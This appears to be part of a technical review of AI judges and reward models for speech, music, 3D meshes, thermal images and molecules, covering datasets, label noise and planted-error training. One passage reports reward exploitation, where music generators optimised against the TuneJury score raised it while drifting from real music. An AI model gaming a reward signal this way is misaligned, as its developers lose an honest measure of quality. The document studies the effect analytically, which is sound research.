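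1. They trained models to label emotion, sarcasm, age and gender on recordings of the same sentences in different styles, so that the words couldn't reveal the label.
2. One model transcribes the user's speech and the reply. The labelling models add the style of each, and another model describes the tone.
3. A text model reads all of this and scores the reply from 1 to 5.

Yang and colleagues report that the resulting scores correlate better with human scores than those from audio models that judge the recordings directly. The method still has the limits of any stand-in input, because the text model can't check the labels against the audio.

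The full procedure was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained a single reward model to reproduce its scores. A voice assistant trained on that model's scores gave replies rated over 10% more appropriate than those of an assistant trained only on example conversations. It also needed only 10 hours of examples to match an assistant trained on five times as many. The researchers promise to release their data, code and models.

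### Human and machine labels for music

CMI-Pref lets researchers compare human and machine labels directly. Its 31 annotators compared music from 23 systems. For the larger set, Qwen3-Omni labelled 130,000 pairs, and Ma and colleagues kept the 110,000 that passed a consistency check. They trained the same small network, attached to an existing music encoder, on different combinations of labels:

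| Training labels | CMI-Pref (% correct) | Music Arena (% correct) | PAM (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 machine labels | 71.1 | 64.3 | 0.39 |
| 6,647 human labels | 72.2 | 71.3 | 0.26 |
| Machine labels first, then human | 76.1 | 73.4 | 0.55 |

PAM is a set of 500 clips rated by listeners. The human labels include part of CMI-Pref but nothing from Music Arena or PAM, so those two are better tests of how a judge handles unfamiliar data. On Music Arena, a judge trained on the human labels scored 7 points higher than one trained on 17 times as many machine labels. Adding the machine labels to the human ones gained another 2 points, which could be chance. On PAM, adding them made a large difference.

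The trained judge beat general-purpose models. It matched annotators' choices on musicality in 78.2% of CMI-Pref pairs, compared with 70.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. When three people relabelled these pairs, they agreed with the original choice 75.2% of the time, so the judge did about as well as another annotator. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to under 4 points on unfamiliar data from Music Arena.

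More surprisingly, the judge trained only on Qwen3-Omni's labels was better than Qwen3-Omni, by 70.8% to 60.4% on musicality. Averaging out errors could explain part of this. Suppose listeners prefer clip A with probability p, and the labelling model reverses their verdict with probability e, whatever the clips sound like. The share of labels that favour A is then p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which can be written as

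½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If the label error rate e is below one half, the clip that listeners prefer still gets most of the labels, so a judge can learn the correct order from enough examples. The number of labels it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². With e = 0.4, the 110,000 machine labels would be about as useful as 110,000 × 0.2² = 4,400 error-free ones.

Errors that depend on the sound, such as a preference for louder clips, don't average out, so the new judge learns them. Asking the labelling model twice does little to catch these errors. Qwen3-Omni repeated its verdict on musicality 94.4% of the time, although about 40% of its verdicts differed from people's.

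Human labels can correct some of what a judge learns from a model. The music judge agreed with Qwen3-Omni on 80.6% of musicality verdicts after training on machine labels. After further training on human labels, agreement fell to 63.7% and the judge's accuracy rose.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a music judge needs machine labels by training TuneJury only on human ones, 17,554 pairs. It scored 71.9% on Music Arena and 71.4% on CMI-Pref. The judge by Ma and colleagues scored higher on CMI-Pref, but it had trained on part of that dataset. A version of TuneJury with the same type of music encoder as that judge reached 76.8% on CMI-Pref without training on it. The encoder therefore seems to explain much of the gap, and machine labels may be unnecessary when there are enough human ones.

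The Music Arena scores may already be close to the limit set by differences in taste. Two of TuneJury's developers judged 30 pairs from that test. One matched the original vote on only 19 pairs, and the other on 21.

### Optimising music for the judge's score

TuneJury is more accurate when two clips' scores are far apart, with accuracy of about 46% for the closest pairs and 97% for those with the largest gaps. A developer could use it to discard clearly bad clips, but small differences in score are unreliable.

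Kim and colleagues also used the score to improve music generators. When they adjusted the starting noise of Stable Audio Open Small, its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but its output's distance from a reference set of real music also rose, from 1.07 to 1.57. TangoFlux, a weaker generator, improved on both measures. Repeatedly retraining a third generator on its own highest-scoring clips eventually made its scores collapse.

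The researchers argue that this kind of reward exploitation is evidence that TuneJury has learned real preferences, because a random score wouldn't produce it. But a consistently biased score, such as one that is higher for louder music, could produce the same pattern. The researchers also measured the gains with TuneJury's own scores, so the gains don't show that listeners would prefer the new music.

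TuneJury also underrates real music. Listeners in PAM rated real recordings above the output of all four generators, but TuneJury ranked the recordings below the output of two. Its training data has few real recordings, and crowdworkers preferred those to generated music only about 59% of the time.

The judge may also score all of a new generator's music too high or too low. Kim and colleagues correct this by fitting one adjustment per generator to a small number of new human votes. This was as accurate as retraining the judge and needed about 25 times fewer votes.

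### Missing languages and sounds

The public speech preferences come from a narrow group of listeners. SpeechJudge's annotators work in China and speak English as a second language, and they agreed less often on English than on Chinese. A judge trained on their choices may miss unnatural stress that a native English speaker would notice. The clips are also mostly read sentences, not spontaneous conversation.

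Judges may transfer between some languages. In *SpeechCritic*, a judge trained on Japanese scored 65.9% on Spanish, almost the same as one trained on Spanish (66.0%). Both used English originals and the same set of questions, so the result may not extend to languages with less training data or to other tasks.

None of the resources in the table covers sound effects, such as footsteps, rain or machinery. Omni-RewardBench includes generated sound, but it has too few pairs to train and test a judge. The music results suggest that a few thousand human labels would be a useful start. At SpeechJudge's rate, 5,000 pairs would cost about $3,500, plus the cost of replacing unusable ones.

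## Public data for judges of 3D shapes, thermal images and molecules

Public preference data for 3D shapes is now about as plentiful as for music. For thermal images and molecules, the best-documented public datasets mostly contain captions or question-answer pairs. A model can learn from these what an image or structure contains, but they include no bad answers. Training a judge also requires people's verdicts on outputs, or outputs with their errors marked. A dash in the tables below means that users need to check the size, terms or download with the dataset's owners.

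### Data for 3D shapes

In *3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), paid annotators compared and scored generated objects. *DreamCS* (Zou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced 3D-MeshPref, in which a language model scored meshes and people corrected many of the scores. An older set, 3DRewardDB, holds expert comparisons. The *Reward3D* model page (Hugging Face user yejunliang23) links to it and offers a trained judge under an MIT licence. *T23D-CompBench* has meshes annotated on twelve qualities, such as missing or surplus geometry. LIRIS's *Textured Mesh Quality Assessment dataset* contains meshes that researchers damaged on purpose. For perception, *Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of indoor scenes stored as point clouds: ScanQA, CLEVR3D-REAL and SceneVerse.

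| Resource | Kind of data | Size | Form | Licence and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DGen-Bench | Preferences and ratings | 13,680 pairs, 11,220 rated objects | 3D files and renders | MIT for prompts and labels, each generator's terms for its objects; on Hugging Face, according to the paper |
| 3DRewardDB | Preferences | 25,300 pairs, only partly public | Renders from four sides | –; linked from the Reward3D page |
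| 3D-MeshPref | Ratings, partly by a model | Over 30,000 meshes | Meshes | – |
| T23D-CompBench | Ratings | About 3,600 meshes | Textured meshes | CC BY 4.0; on Hugging Face |
| LIRIS meshes | Planted errors, some with ratings | 343,000 meshes, 3,000 of them rated | Textured meshes | –; on the LIRIS site |
| 3D-DefectBench | Labelled errors | 1,006 objects, plus 129 labelled by artists | Generated objects | – |
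| ScanQA, CLEVR3D-REAL, SceneVerse | Questions and captions | – | Point clouds of rooms | – |

Liu, Ma and Fang describe HP3D, another set of expert preferences. In *Gen3DEval*, Maiti (2025) avoided most of the labelling by training a judge on synthetic preferences.

None of the preference sets in the table contains human judgments of point clouds. A developer can sample points from the surface of a mesh, but the annotators judged a solid object, so their verdicts do not cover faults specific to point clouds, such as gaps or uneven spacing.

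### How 3DGen-Bench gathered preferences

Zhang and colleagues wrote or collected 510 text prompts and 510 picture prompts. Nine generators used the text prompts and 13 used the picture prompts, producing 11,220 objects. For each comparison, annotators watched videos of two objects turning through 360 degrees. One video showed the colours, another showed the bare shape, and a third showed the direction each part of the surface faces. The annotators chose the better object on each of five qualities: plausible shape, fine detail, texture, the fit between texture and shape, and the match with the prompt.

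Annotators saw all the objects made from the same prompt together and had to rank them before scoring, which makes scores comparable within a prompt. Two people scored each object, but only about half of the comparisons had a second annotator.

The 47 annotators earned $6 an hour and about $4,700 in total, which implies about 783 hours of work. That averages roughly a minute for each comparison or scoring, in which an annotator had to watch several videos and give five verdicts. The labels were far cheaper than SpeechJudge's, but annotators had little time to look for subtle faults.

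Zhang and colleagues trained two judges on this data. 3DGen-Score is built on CLIP, the older image encoder, and receives four coloured views of a shape and four views showing the direction of its surfaces. For example, it estimates how well the shape matches the prompt from the similarity between the prompt and the coloured views. 3DGen-Eval is a vision-language model that also explains its verdicts, which it learned to do from explanations generated by GPT-4V.

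The first two columns of results below show agreement on single pairs, and the last two show Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking of the generators and the annotators' ranking. All values are averages over the five qualities.

| Judge | Pairs, from text | Pairs, from pictures | Ranking, from text | Ranking, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DGen-Score | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.711 | 0.856 |
| 3DGen-Eval | 0.672 | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.744 |
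| GPT-4V, prompted | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.622 | 0.600 |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.635 | 0.210 |
| OpenShape | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.029 | 0.607 |

(The paper prints 0.670 for GPT-4V on pairs from pictures, but its five scores average 0.690.)

The figures for pairs look like accuracy but aren't. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the left object, and q is 1 when people chose that object, 0 when they chose the other and 0.5 for a tie, each pair scores

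pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A judge that picks every winner with 51% confidence would score only 0.51. This puts the untrained measures at a disadvantage, because their raw scores differ very little between objects. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, for instance, convert to a probability of just 0.512. OpenShape, the only scorer in the table that takes point clouds, scored 0.500 on pairs from pictures, the same as guessing, yet it ranked the generators about as well as GPT-4V did.

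The rankings are a fairer comparison, and 3DGen-Score still does better. Its τ of 0.856 means that it put about 93% of pairs of generators in the right order, compared with 80% for GPT-4V. But the generators differed enormously in quality. The annotators' Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins, ranged from 546 to 1,304 for the 13 picture-based generators, so the best would beat the worst about 99% of the time. GPT-4V is also a 2023 model, and the researchers could afford to test it on only 40 objects.

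On 130 pairs involving a generator absent from the training data, 3DGen-Score's lead over GPT-4V shrank, with scores of 0.780 and 0.763. On 120 pairs from 3DRewardDB, 3DGen-Score scored 0.716 and GPT-4V 0.676, while 3DGen-Eval fell to 0.576, below untrained CLIP. 3DRewardDB has no normal maps (images showing surface direction), so another model estimated them, which may have lowered 3DGen-Eval's score.

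### Ratings that began with a language model

3D-MeshPref has more objects than 3DGen-Bench, but its labels are weaker. Zou and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They took 23,000 point clouds from Cap3D and converted them into meshes. Filtering left just over 20,000.
2. They added more than 10,000 unfinished meshes from two text-to-3D generators, so that a judge could also grade work in progress.
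3. Llama-Mesh, a language model that reads meshes, scored each one from 0 to 5 for its match with the caption, its plausibility and its completeness. The researchers averaged three runs.
4. People rescored the meshes to which Llama-Mesh had given more than 2.
5. Meshes with a final score of at least 4 became "preferred" examples, and those with 3.5 or less became "dispreferred" ones.

The fourth step corrects scores that are too high, which Zou and colleagues had found to be the usual error. It can't correct the score of a good mesh that Llama-Mesh rated 1, because no person reviewed that mesh. In a check on 300 pairs with known winners, Llama-Mesh chose correctly 93.6% of the time. Each pair had one good and one bad example, so the check gives little evidence of how accurately Llama-Mesh judges close cases.

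The preferred and dispreferred meshes usually show different objects, so the standard training method, which compares two outputs for one prompt, doesn't apply. The researchers instead trained their judge, RewardCS, to predict the scores and to keep the two groups apart in its internal representation. If p and q are the distributions of the two groups, the measure of separation is the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence:

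D = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ]

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Zou and colleagues prove that, with enough data, unpaired examples give nearly the same D as paired ones.

The proof assumes that the good and bad meshes come from the same mix of prompts, but the published examples suggest they don't. A rectangular table scored 4.88 and a cuboid 4.81, while three sofas scored between 0.51 and 2.01. If simple objects usually score higher, a judge can separate good meshes from bad by recognising box-like shapes, without assessing quality. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing meshes only within a category, such as sofas with other sofas.

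RewardCS takes the mesh itself, so unlike a judge of pictures it has access to surfaces that no camera shows, but it doesn't receive the texture. On 83% of 200 new objects, its score fell in the same quarter-point band as Llama-Mesh's. This suggests that RewardCS learned to imitate Llama-Mesh, which also supplied the first draft of its training labels. A user study is more informative. People rated the plausibility of shapes from a generator guided by RewardCS at 3.69 out of 5 when RewardCS had been trained with the separation term, and 2.48 when it hadn't.

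### Data for thermal images

Xiong and colleagues trained their model on three thermal datasets: IR-TD, Infrared-LLaVA and the thermal part of VS-TDX. Together these cover captions, question answering, recognition, counting and finding objects. ThermEval and IF-Bench provide questions designed for testing.

| Resource | Kind of data | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-TD | Captions and questions | – | Thermal images, some with a matching ordinary photo |
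| Infrared-LLaVA | Questions | – | Training data and a test with six tasks, including counting pedestrians and assessing safety |
| VS-TDX | Perception data | – | Several sensors, one of them thermal |
| ThermEval | Questions | About 55,000 | Includes images with a temperature for every pixel |
| IF-Bench | Questions | 680 | Multiple-choice test |
| *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* | Human labels on explanations | 48 | A check on two judges |

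All but the last of these are perception data. IR-TD's captions need particular care because some describe a thermal image together with an ordinary photo. If a caption says that a car is red, a model trained on it with only the thermal image learns to invent colours. A judge trained this way would approve visible-light claims that it should reject.

The only human verdicts on thermal outputs in this table cover 48 items, far too few to train a judge. Ratings of fused images, in which software merges an infrared picture with an ordinary one, measure how good the merged picture looks. They suit a different task from judging thermal descriptions, which requires checking whether a statement about heat is true.

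### Data for molecules

| Resource | Kind of data | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolLangData | Descriptions | 163,111 | A full account of each molecule's structure; on Hugging Face, according to the paper |
| Mol-LLaMA's instruction data | Explanations and conversations | 284,000 | Structure, chemistry and biology, written and filtered by GPT-4o |
| MolErr2Fix | Labelled errors | 1,193 | Experts' explanations and corrections for descriptions of 525 molecules |
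| ChemExplain | Ratings | 600 questions | Chemists' ratings of exam questions, not of answers |

The only check on Mol-LLaMA's data is GPT-4o's own ratings. In *MolLangData*, Cai, He and colleagues (2026) described only molecular structure, which can be checked exactly. They required that a reader could rebuild the molecule from its description alone.

The researchers started with systematic IUPAC names from PubChem. They extended OPSIN, a program that converts such names into structures, to also record how rings join and where each group attaches. GPT-5.2 received this record with the name and the SMILES string and wrote a description, averaging 261 words. It then counted the non-hydrogen atoms in its description, and the researchers discarded the description if the count was wrong. The work cost over $20,000, or about 12 cents per description.

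To test the result, Cai and colleagues took 2,000 descriptions at random and gave GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro up to three attempts each to rebuild the molecule. A description passed if all three models succeeded. Of the 1,256 that passed this way, experts checked a sample of 200 and found no mistakes. The other 744 went to chemists with drawing software, who also had three attempts each. A description failed only if two chemists couldn't rebuild the molecule.

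In total, 1,972 descriptions (98.6%) passed. At that rate, the full set contains about 2,300 faulty ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a reader with three attempts can sometimes succeed despite vague wording.

Rebuilding could also be a way to judge descriptions. A model converts the description into a structure, and a program compares that structure with the real molecule. Cai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do the conversion, which raised its success rate from 12.5% to 85.0%. Of the 16 larger models they tested, only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. But on two sets of descriptions written by experts, the small model succeeded only 65% and 72% of the time. A judge that rejected every description it failed to convert correctly would reject about a third of these correct descriptions. The method also can't handle a true but partial statement, such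 as "this molecule contains an amide", because many molecules fit it.

### Making judge data by planting errors

Perception datasets pair a signal with a correct description. Changing one fact in the description, or one part of the signal, produces a bad version to compare with the good one, without anyone having to label the pair.

If a description of paracetamol says that the hydroxyl group is on the ring carbon opposite the nitrogen, changing "opposite" to "next to" makes it describe `CC(=O)Nc1ccccc1O` instead of `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. RDKit's canonical forms of the two strings differ, so they represent different molecules and the altered text is false. This check is needed because rings are often symmetrical, and moving a group to the equivalent carbon on the other side of the ring changes the wording but not the molecule.

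Suppose a thermal image shows two people side by side, and its temperature data gives average forehead temperatures of 34.1 °C on the left and 32.6 °C on the right. "The person on the left has the warmer forehead" is true, and the same sentence with "right" is false. Mirroring the image makes the first sentence false and the second true. If the dataset pairs both sentences with both versions of the image, the judge has to use the image to tell which sentence is true.

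Deleting a back leg from the mesh of a chair and sampling points from the intact and damaged versions gives a pair of 3D shapes in which the intact chair should win. If both clouds have 8,192 points and the leg was 5% of the surface, the points on the damaged chair are about 5% denser, and a judge could learn to detect the higher density instead of the missing leg. Varying the number of points in both versions removes this clue. If the judge receives pictures, at least one view must show where the leg was.

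Researchers at LIRIS did something similar, making 343,000 damaged meshes from 55 originals, mainly by compressing the shape or texture too far. They then had 4,513 people rate 3,000 of the damaged meshes, which produced over 148,000 scores. Because the damage was deliberate, it is known which version of a mesh is worse, and the ratings measure how much the damage bothers people.

The main risk is that planted errors differ from real ones. A compressed mesh has rough surfaces and blurred textures, while a generator may fuse two legs together or put a face on both sides of a head. A judge trained only on compression damage may miss the generator's faults. For molecules, the effect can be estimated from MolErr2Fix. Mistakes about functional groups, counts, handedness and positions, which are the easiest to plant, make up 56% of the errors in MolErr2Fix. A judge that caught 95% of these but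 only 30% of the rest would catch 0.56 × 95% + 0.44 × 30% = 66% of real errors, although it would score 95% on a test made of planted errors.

The mix of real errors also depends on which model made them. In the 28 MolLangData descriptions that failed, GPT-5.2 named every ring system and side group but made local errors, such as attaching a group in the wrong place. The older models in MolErr2Fix often got the functional groups themselves wrong. A developer should therefore collect real mistakes from the models the judge will grade, and plant errors in similar proportions.

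Having models rebuild molecules from their descriptions can reveal real mistakes in the descriptions without chemists. If several strong models independently rebuild the same wrong molecule, the description is probably at fault. For 3D shapes, the defects that people marked in 3D-DefectBench could serve as a test with no planted errors.

### A model for several senses as a starting point

A judge trained on such data needs a base model that can process that type of input. UniSense, which Xiong and colleagues described in October 2026, accepts text, images, video, speech and eight less common signals, including thermal images and point clouds. It doesn't cover molecules as a separate modality.

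The researchers built it on Qwen3.5, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Thermal images pass through the usual image encoder. For a point cloud, the model samples 32,768 points, sorts them into 1,024 groups of 32 neighbours and turns each group into a vector, which goes through the same encoder. Training used about a million examples in two stages. The first taught the model to connect each signal with captions. The second added small networks inside the language model, each processing only one kind of signal, and kept the language model's original weights fixed.

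On the Infrared-LLaVA test, the larger version of UniSense answered 70.2% of questions correctly without training on the test's tasks and 89.9% with it. The older Infrared-LLaVA model scored 56.6% without that training and 79.0% with it. The published comparison includes no current general-purpose models, so it doesn't show whether UniSense interprets thermal images better than a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

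UniSense's results on point clouds are mixed. When it answered questions about rooms using only points, it scored 74.3 on CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Two older models, LL3DA and Scene-LLM, scored 76.8 and 80.0 with the same input, although UniSense beat both on METEOR, another overlap measure. Adding pictures raised its CIDEr score to 99.6, the best in the comparison. It evidently gets much of the information it needs for such questions from the pictures. Its point-cloud training also used rooms, so a developer would need to test it on single objects before using it to judge them.

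UniSense learned to describe signals and answer questions about them, so grading would be a new task for it. A developer could fine-tune its language model on a small set of written judgments, as Ko and colleagues did for Flex-Judge, and add pairs with planted errors in thermal images and point clouds. As with Flex-Mol-LLaMA, the separately trained parts might not work well together, so the developer should repeat the perception tests after fine-tuning.
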